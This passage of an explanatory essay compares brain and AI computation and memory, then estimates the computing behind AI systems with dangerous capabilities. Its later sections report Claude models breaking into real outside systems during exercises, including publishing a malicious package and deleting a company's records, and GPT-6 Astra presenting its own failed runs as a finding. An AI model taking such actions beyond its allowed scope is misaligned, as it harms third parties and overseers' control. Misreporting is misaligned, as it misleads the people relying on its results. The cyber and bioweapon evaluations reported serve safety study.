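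This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. Many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. In 1991 Moravec rated the average computer as a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. By these ratings, the computer's ability relative to a person's varied by a factor of a trillion depending on the task. The perception figure appears to come from dividing his estimate for the brain at the time, 10^13 calculations a second, by the speed of an ordinary computer, about 10^7. It was not a test result.

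Moravec's explanation was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have evolved to do these jobs very efficiently, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that for evolution to make us very good at a skill, the skill has to be valuable for survival as well as old. Communication is old, but computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil suggests that being good at communicating brought little advantage while other members of the species were bad at it. He also suggests that the paradox surprises people because they judge a task to be hard if the best performers are much better than everyone else, as in chess. They therefore underestimate seeing and walking, which nearly everyone does well because evolution has already removed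 most of the variation.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes nearly all of this. The essay points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find these less interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ. The essay also challenges the evolutionary story, because reasoning outside closed systems such as chess depends on common sense and may not be a separate, recent skill.

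These are good objections to using the paradox to forecast what AI will do next. Vision was a standard example of a task that was hard for computers until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. But the essay accepts that some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, which is enough to show that the adder is not typical.

Vision also continued to require a lot of computation after computers became good at it. EfficientNet-B2, the picture-sorting program mentioned earlier, needs about a billion FLOP to name the object in one picture. A 6502 with enough memory could run it too, but would take about 12 days per picture if each FLOP took a thousand ticks. People can do this in about a tenth of a second.

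Robots have made real but uneven progress with movement. Driverless cars and trucks are on public roads, more than 15 years after Waymo began testing there, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes the cars as much safer than human drivers. *Not Boring*, an investor's newsletter, describes robots that fold clothes, make coffee and do the dishes in laboratories. It argues that the remaining difficulty is the range of tasks, places and unusual cases that robots meet outside them, but a newsletter is weak evidence for the state of a whole field.

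Robots may not need more computing power. Erdil estimates that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and learn from far more data. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks it still does better. If he is right, the brain does some tasks with less computation than any existing program, although it uses more than a program does for arithmetic.

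### More transistors than neurons

The machines that run today's leading AI have more transistors than a human brain has neurons, although people answering the sceptic often claim that computers need far fewer parts than brains. The chip maker NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, nearly four times the number of neurons in the brain. Its predecessor, Blackwell, has 208 billion. NVIDIA also links 72 Rubin GPUs in one cabinet, for a total of about 24 trillion transistors.

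Whether the machine or the brain has more parts depends on which parts you count. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and matching that number in transistors would take four or more of these cabinets. A simple gate usually takes about four transistors, so one Rubin GPU could have at most 84 billion gates, almost exactly the number of neurons in a brain. This match is a coincidence, and the actual number of gates is lower because many of the transistors store data.

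Built entirely from one common type of gate, the adder needs nine gates per column, or about 2,300 transistors in all. A Rubin GPU has nearly 150 million times as many. AI programs need all this hardware to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions without making users wait 12 days for an answer.

### No fixed exchange rate

Even a 64-bit addition has no fixed gate count. It can take five gates, 320 or more, depending on how quickly the result is needed. There is probably no fixed number of gates equal to one neuron either.

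Estimates for a single neuron differ much more. Moravec divided his 100 million MIPS by 100 billion neurons and got 1,000 instructions a second for each. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but he meant it for efficient programs that do the combined job of about a thousand neurons without copying any of them. The artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to copy one simulated neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, 20 million times as much. Carlsmith likewise warns in his report for Open Philanthropy that his 10^15 FLOP/s is not the one figure "equivalent" to a brain.

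In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec describes a trade-off behind these differences. A programmer who copies each neuron needs a lot of computing power but doesn't have to discover how the circuit works. Replacing larger pieces of the brain with a program that does the same job needs less computing power, but finding that program could be extremely difficult.

Finding it would be easier if researchers could tell what a circuit does by observing it. Jonas and Kording tested this by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the 6502 processor, which engineers understand completely. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light, but the five examples in their paper had no direct part in setting that brightness. The average activity in different areas of the chip also had rhythms like a brain's.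 None of the methods revealed how the processor works. They might do better on brains, which differ from processors in many ways, but Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect that.

For most of the brain, then, nobody can say what job logic gates would have to take over, let alone how many it would take. We can't infer how many gates a machine would need to plan or persuade from either the 320-gate adder or the brain's 86 billion neurons. Those figures have to come from machines that actually do such work.

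## How many bits does a capable mind have to store?

A machine that does a brain's work needs room for what it knows as well as speed. Estimates of how much a brain stores run from about a hundred megabytes to a thousand terabytes, largely because people are measuring different things. The brain's synapses have a physical capacity, a person uses some of it by learning, and the genes carry instructions for building a brain that can learn in the first place. (A byte is eight bits. A megabyte is a million bytes, a gigabyte is a thousand megabytes and a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes.)

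### The capacity of the synapses

Most neuroscientists think that the brain keeps its memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would hold one bit. A synapse with 26 distinguishable strengths would hold 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated the number of strengths at 26 in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, by studying the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories.

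The researchers compared pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre occasionally makes on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes and belong to the same cell, so they ought to be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The researchers found ten such pairs in a block of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which they had reconstructed from electron microscope images, and added seven from two other animals. They measured size instead of strength, because bigger synapses are stronger. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8%, while the largest synapses in the block were 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Raising the standard to 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

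For a whole human brain, the sum is:

10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10^14 bits ≈ 59 terabytes

With 10^15 synapses, the total would be ten times as large. Seventeen pairs from rats are weak evidence about every synapse in a human brain, and those in the cerebellum or the visual cortex may well be different. Synapses are also unreliable, since many spikes arrive without releasing any chemical. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse receiving one spike a second would have to average over at least 2 to 22 minutes of activity to set its strength that precisely.

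The sum leaves out information stored by changing where the synapses are. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives simple upper limits on the information stored in synapses' strengths and locations, but notes that only an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse directly would reach them. A brain has to retrieve its memories through noisy spikes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think the total for strengths alone is already a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every possible combination of strengths would make a working brain.

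*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a larger figure of 10^15 bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. It cites Bartol and colleagues for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but they found 4.7 bits, which is 26 states. Even at 4.7 bits each, 10^15 synapses would store only about 590 terabytes.

A brain simulation also has to store the wiring, and *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) includes models that add each synapse's position and size. But even if a machine needed the brain's full capacity of 59 terabytes, existing supercomputers could supply it, since the fast memory on CerebroSim's nodes could hold about 20 times that much.

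### What a person remembers

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* argues against estimating memory capacity by counting synapses. The brain is highly redundant and poorly understood, so the large number of synapses doesn't show that all of them add to memory. The alternative is to measure what people remember.

Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used several methods to estimate how much information people hold in long-term memory. (He is not the physicist behind the limit on erasing bits.) He combined measured rates at which people take in information with the rates at which they lose it. He also calculated how much information people would need to do what they do from memory. The estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Thirty years of waking life, at 16 hours a day, is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so an adult who remembers 10^9 bits has kept an average of 1.6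 bits per waking second.

That sounds far too low, but people also take in and act on information slowly. Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of this rate for many activities and found that most were near 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist copying a manuscript hits ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second. The typist slows sharply if the letters are random.

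Memory contests give similar figures without depending on finger speed. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 2^226 orders, so memorising one takes 226 bits. The 2018 record holder did it in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, is 5 bits a second. Rates are higher for some everyday activities, at 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech, although Zheng and Meister think the speech figure doesn't allow for all the redundancy in language. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

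If a person stored everything at this rate and forgot none of it, 30 waking years would come to:

10 bits per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds = 6.3 × 10^9 bits ≈ 790 megabytes

Zheng and Meister make the more generous assumption that someone learns 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping, and still get less than 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's 18 bits a second, the total would be about 7 gigabytes.

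People with extraordinary memories don't seem to be exceptions. One artist draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Zheng and Meister suppose that he correctly recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air. That is about 10,000 bits, or 4 bits a second. Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books, is a harder case. At a million characters each, the books would fill 9 gigabytes as plain text. But at one bit per character they contain only about 1.1 gigabytes of information, which he could have taken in over 30 years at 14 bits a second.

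### What the 10 bits leave out

The rate of 10 bits a second counts only choices that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing as an example. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. The senses deliver far more information than this, as the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion.

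The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they argue that this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information that passes through a person. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

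Storage needs depend on how much of this traffic leaves a lasting trace. Most of it can't, because at a billion bits a second, a person would fill all 4.7 × 10^14 bits of synaptic capacity in five and a half days. But a brain could easily keep more than 10 bits a second. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle has stored information that a typing test wouldn't detect, and nobody has measured how many bits it takes.

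Zheng and Meister reply that no one has made a convincing proposal for how unconscious experience could store a lot of information. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself, but it only had to absorb that edges now fell within a 40-degree range instead of 180 degrees, which is log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. This example shows that learning one general fact about what the world looks like takes very little storage, but it doesn't cover the thousands of particular movements and sounds that a person also learns.

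Even a much higher rate would leave most of the capacity unused. If people stored 1,000 bits a second, a hundred times Zheng and Meister's figure, they would store 79 gigabytes during their waking hours over 30 years, a little over a thousandth of the 59-terabyte capacity.

### Instructions for building a learner

A newborn has learned very little but already has a brain that can learn. Much of the information behind that brain is in the genome, which has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and so holds two bits:

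3.1 × 10^9 bases × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes

Zheng and Meister treat this as a very loose upper limit on what nature contributes to the brain. Only a small fraction of the bases encode genes, and not all of those genes are active in the brain.

The genome has only about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, so genes can't set each synapse individually. Instead, they supply rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. The human retina, for example, has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. A cell's type determines which other types it connects to, so a change in a single gene can alter the wiring in thousands of places.

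The genome is not a strict limit for a machine, though. DNA needs the egg cell's machinery to read it, and the chemistry of growing tissue shapes development in ways the genes don't specify. A programmer might have to write some of this into the software. The 775 megabytes also describe only one design, and another could need a longer or shorter description. A short description can still produce a large system, since a program of a few lines can fill any amount of memory. But the genome suggests that a capable learner doesn't need terabytes of built-in design, unless the egg cell contributes far more information than its DNA does.

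### How much a parameter holds

An AI model's file is mostly a list of its parameters, so its size is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with 10^12 parameters, at the top of the range given earlier for the largest networks, would take up 2 terabytes. That is about a thirtieth of the brain's synaptic capacity, but hundreds of times Zheng and Meister's estimate of what a person could learn in a century.

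File size overstates how much information a model stores, because most of the digits in a parameter add little to what it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information fits in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models of the same general kind as GPT-3 on random sequences. Random sequences have no patterns to discover, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Someone with the trained model can then write the sequences in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. The team kept increasing the amount of data until this number stopped growing.

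The amount of information that models could hold levelled off at about 3.5 bits per parameter when they stored each parameter in 16 bits. Storing each parameter in 32 bits raised this only to 3.8, so doubling the file size increased capacity by less than a tenth. The team's overall figure is 3.6.

At that rate, the estimates for people correspond to these model sizes:

| What has to fit | Bits | Storage | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
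|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's memories (Landauer) | 10^9 | 125 MB | 280 million |
| 30 waking years at 10 bits a second | 6.3 × 10^9 | 790 MB | 1.8 billion |
| 100 sleepless years at 10 bits a second | 3.2 × 10^10 | 3.9 GB | 8.8 billion |
| Every synapse's strength | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 TB | 130 trillion |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the models in these tests had at most 7 million parameters and other tests give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to models memorising random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, Landauer's 10^9 bits would need 1.25 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model.

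Memorising is also different from being capable. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised it until they ran out of capacity. When given more text than they could memorise, they kept less about particular passages and learned more about general patterns. A model that has learned a pattern can save space, just as someone who knows how to add doesn't need to store the answer to every sum. A model with room for a lifetime of human memories could therefore be much more or much less capable than a person, depending on what it has learned to do with them.

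### Byrnes's ten gigabytes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates how much information a brain stores by comparing it with a language model. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information a language model also contains, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. He thinks GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes without losing much, and that it contains about 100 times more of this information than any person does. A person would then store about one gigabyte of it. If the rest of the cortex is equally full, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

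Each of these steps is a guess. The total amounts to storing 100 bits per second for 25 years, which he thinks is, if anything, too high. He later considered 100 gigabytes instead and said the change would make little difference to his wider argument.

Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, several thousand times less than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated a synapse can store. Byrnes's main explanation is that synapses perform calculations as well as store information, so information used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses, while a computer would need only one copy. For example, the visual cortex, like the retina, repeats its circuits across the image, and hundreds of thousands of small patches may each have to learn separately how to detect an edge. But Byrnes acknowledges that vision takes up only about 18%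 of the cortex and that he has no equally clear explanation for most of the rest.

Zheng and Meister find little evidence for a seemingly simpler explanation, that the brain keeps spare neurons in case others fail. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with very little overlap, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the scene. This evidence counts against duplicate neurons, but a single neuron could still spread one piece of information over many of its synapses.

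### Does the spare room do anything?

One critic objected that Byrnes assumes what he has to prove, since his estimate works only if a language model from 2022 or earlier already stored everything that human language requires. If people understand language more deeply than those models did, they might store information that the models lacked, and an estimate based on the models would leave it out. Byrnes answered that his critics also make an assumption when they treat the synapse count as usable capacity. A memory chip that keeps three copies of every bit to guard against errors can hold only a third as much data as its number of cells suggests.

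He also asked what the missing hundreds or thousands of gigabytes could contain. Engineers have built programs that recognise speech, produce it, pick out objects in images and control robots, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte. This only partly answers the objection, because those programs didn't match people at everything either. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage is in working out how to do something they have never done, and he attributes this more to how the brain learns than to how much it knows.

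The critics have a stronger argument about learning. A learner could need much more storage than its final knowledge takes up, because it may have to keep track of a huge number of weak hunches, nearly all of which turn out to be wrong. Networks with more parameters than they need can often learn from fewer examples, and people learn language from perhaps a ten-thousandth of the text that a large model trains on. Landauer similarly speculated in 1986 that people recall facts so flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than their memories require.

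Byrnes accepts that extra capacity helps but doubts that it explains a surplus of a thousand times or more. If a network can shrink by 99.9%, he expects that somebody could find a way to train the small version directly. One critic pointed to a case where saving storage takes extra computing time. Mathematicians can calculate exactly how certain infinitely large networks would learn without storing an infinite number of parameters, but the time this takes grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples take a hundred times as long.

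Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, argues that brains are bulky because this reduces the work needed to run them. A compact store usually takes more work to read. For example, a small neural network can hold a three-dimensional scene, but a program has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large lookup table takes up much more memory but gives the answer in a few steps. Cannell thinks a language model is like the small network, because it uses all its parameters for every word, while the brain is like the table, because it uses only a few of its synapses at a time.

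If Cannell's explanation is right, the brain should need far fewer operations than a language model to produce a similar thought. Byrnes compared one pass through GPT-3, including the work of learning from it, with about a third of a second of activity in the brain's language areas. By his count, GPT-3 needed about a tenth as many operations as the brain. Cannell's count was roughly equal for the two. Neither count shows the large reduction in operations that Cannell's explanation seems to require, but this is weak evidence because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 corresponds to a thought.

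Cannell replies that the brain's extra synapses let it learn from much less data. He thinks brains and AI developers each use less of whatever they are short of. A brain can add synapses fairly easily, but it has only one lifetime of experience to learn from. Developers have plenty of text but limited memory on each GPU, so they build smaller networks and train them for longer.

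## How much computing do AI systems with dangerous capabilities run on?

The neural networks that AI developers train don't simulate a brain, and they can store far less information than a brain's synapses can. Even so, some of them can already break into defended computer networks unaided, which is one of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous.

### Taking over a hardened network

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI language models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of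 its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. An unrelated technical fault ended one more run early.

AISI had given the network strong protections and left no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only a goal and administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. This result is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material, unless the models had seen something very similar before.

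GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April.

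The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. AISI ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI watched for and responded to intruders. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, although the models still had no login details. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most companies use.

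The lack of defenders in these tests may be their most important limitation. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, also tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. But the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

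Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who likewise says the AISI result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

### Four break-ins outside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

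Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also got into outside systems.

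In each run, a single copy of a model did about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It also found no attempt to hide evidence or to coordinate with other copies. As in the AISI test, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products. Anthropic says the filters on one of those products would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. The research organisation METR is investigating all four independently.

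These incidents show that the skill carries over from simulated computers to real ones, though they don't measure what the models could do against an alert defender. A company has little reason to exaggerate an account of its own products attacking third parties.

### Help for someone building a weapon

The evidence on biology is less direct because researchers can't ethically let people finish a weapon to test whether a model helps them make one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In its safety report for them, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

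The next version's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise that included a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. In that scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the participants' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. The model evidently saves experts a lot of time, but that is of limited help if the resulting plans are unworkable.

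### Two operations per parameter

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a short word or part of one. It turns a token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In each layer it multiplies the incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the products, so each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes two FLOP, and the computing needed to run the model is roughly:

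2 × active parameters × tokens per second

The word "active" is needed because many large models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters in the other experts are inactive for that token.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, does publish the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. About 104 billion are active for any one token, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At 50 tokens a second, a little below the 62 at which its predecessor Kimi K3 ran when Moonshot launched it, the sum is:

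2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 50 ≈ 10^13 FLOP/s

This is about a hundredth of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, but still within his range of 10^13 to 10^17, at the bottom. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at the same speed, 200 times less than 10^15. Updating 86 billion of the simplest spiking neurons takes at least 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. El Capitan does enough arithmetic for more than 150,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro writing at this speed.

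Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably worse at hacking than the models that beat Zero Energy. It scored 74.7 and 20.7 on two tests of exploiting software flaws, against 100 and 42.4 for GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Part of the gap is deliberate, because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training material to limit misuse. Metro Libre reports that this cut the model's score on another hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of working at a computer's command line.

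Haigh expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because they have been four to six months behind the leading models. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months, according to AISI, which cautions that we can't infer from the narrower gap whether downloadable models will repeat the leading models' latest jumps. If Haigh is right, people will soon be able to look up the size of a model that can hack as well as the Astra models.

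### What the simple sum leaves out

The figure of 10^13 FLOP/s covers one copy of a model writing at a steady pace. Other ways of using a model can take far more:

| Case | FLOP/s | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion active parameters, 50 tokens a second | 5 × 10^12 | 200 times less |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50 tokens a second | 10^13 | about 100 times less |
| The same, with a million tokens of earlier text | 6 × 10^13 (rough) | about 17 times less |
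| Median GPT-6.2 Astra run, if the model were Kimi's size | 2.7 × 10^14 | about 4 times less |
| 1,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 10^16 | 10 times more |

Models also have to read. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. One copy of a model couldn't normally write that fast, so most of these tokens were probably text that it read, such as the results of its own commands. If it had as many active parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the run would have taken:

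2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 7.31 × 10^7 ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP

Spread over 15.4 hours, this averages 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a machine doing 10^15 FLOP/s could do it in a little over four hours. The estimate could be too low or too high. If the model has 380 billion active parameters, the run averaged 10^15 FLOP/s, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model is that large. Companies usually save intermediate results for text that a model has already processed, so if the 73.1 million tokens include the same passages many times over, the real computation was smaller.

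Long texts require additional computing for attention, the step in which a model identifies the earlier tokens that are relevant to the new token it is writing. In the standard method, each attention layer compares the new token with every earlier token, so the work grows with the length of the text. Suppose a layer represents each token with 10,000 numbers and spends four FLOP on each number, two to calculate how relevant the token is and two to bring in its content. With a million earlier tokens, 24 such layers would need about 10^12 FLOP for every new token, nearly five times as much as the parameters do.

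The 10,000 is a round number for illustration, but the other two figures come from a real model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a network that can take in a million tokens and has 93 layers, 69 of which use a form of attention that needs less computation. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro replaces some of the remaining full-attention layers with layers that process only part of the earlier text, so K3.1 Pro's actual figure should be lower.

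Counting FLOP also leaves out the movement of data, the same bottleneck that held back CerebroSim. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Compressed to 4 bits, it still takes up 1.4 terabytes, several times what one high-end GPU can hold. The active parameters for a single token would then fill 52 gigabytes, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second would have to fetch 2.6 terabytes every second while doing only four FLOP for each byte. Companies reduce this waste by processing many users' tokens together, so that the chips can use a parameter several times per fetch. Fetching is also easier than in a brain simulation, because a model's parameters sit in long blocks instead of being scattered across memory. Still, running one private copy would require much more hardware than it takes to perform 10^13 FLOP/s.

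Copies can also work together. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 write an operating system, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and file storage. A thousand copies the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, all writing at once, would need 10^16 FLOP/s, which is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate but less than a hundredth of El Capitan's capacity.

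Prices provide a rough check that doesn't require knowing a model's size. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens that Kimi K3.1 Pro writes, so 50 tokens a second cost $1.80 an hour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million, or $7.20 an hour at the same speed. Tokens that a model reads cost extra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour in total. Prices can't be converted precisely into FLOP/s, because a company may sell at a profit or a loss. But if a run that costs $11 an hour needed anything like a whole supercomputer, OpenAI would be losing an extraordinary amount on each customer.

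So the computing power used for the Zero Energy result is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and it may have been close to Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. It was almost certainly far below the roughly 10^22 FLOP/s that a detailed electrical simulation of the brain would need.

### Why part of a mind can be enough

A brain also has to balance the body, recognise faces and control the tongue, and a program that breaks into networks needs to do none of this. The goal in Zero Energy was narrow even for hacking. A program can therefore be worse than a person at most things and still be dangerous, just as Stockfish can beat any person at chess but can do nothing else.

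AI systems also benefit from speed. At roughly four characters to a token, a model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 200 characters a second, while a fast typist manages ten. The model also doesn't get tired, even in the fourteenth hour of a run. Haigh advises organisations to fix security flaws within hours instead of days, which makes sense only if attackers have become much quicker at exploiting them.

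The ability to copy AI systems may matter more than either. Raising and training a human expert takes decades and produces only one expert. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as they can pay for.

A model that can attempt a break-in many times can be less reliable on each attempt. If one attempt has a 5% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100). In practice, repeated attempts would help less than this because they wouldn't be independent. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and a defender who notices the first few attempts can prepare for the rest. Even so, an attacker can tolerate failures that an employer could not.

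### Failing at an office job

The same generation of models does poorly by employers' standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over Zero Energy 12 times out of 12.

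In an earlier round of tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded AI models' work on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The two best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Every submission from these two models would have gone back for revision if a person had handed it in.

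Some of the mistakes were basic errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

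The test is slightly biased against the models, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But it is still evidence against any claim that these systems match people at every kind of task. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, reaches a similar conclusion in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but well behind people in parts of many tasks.

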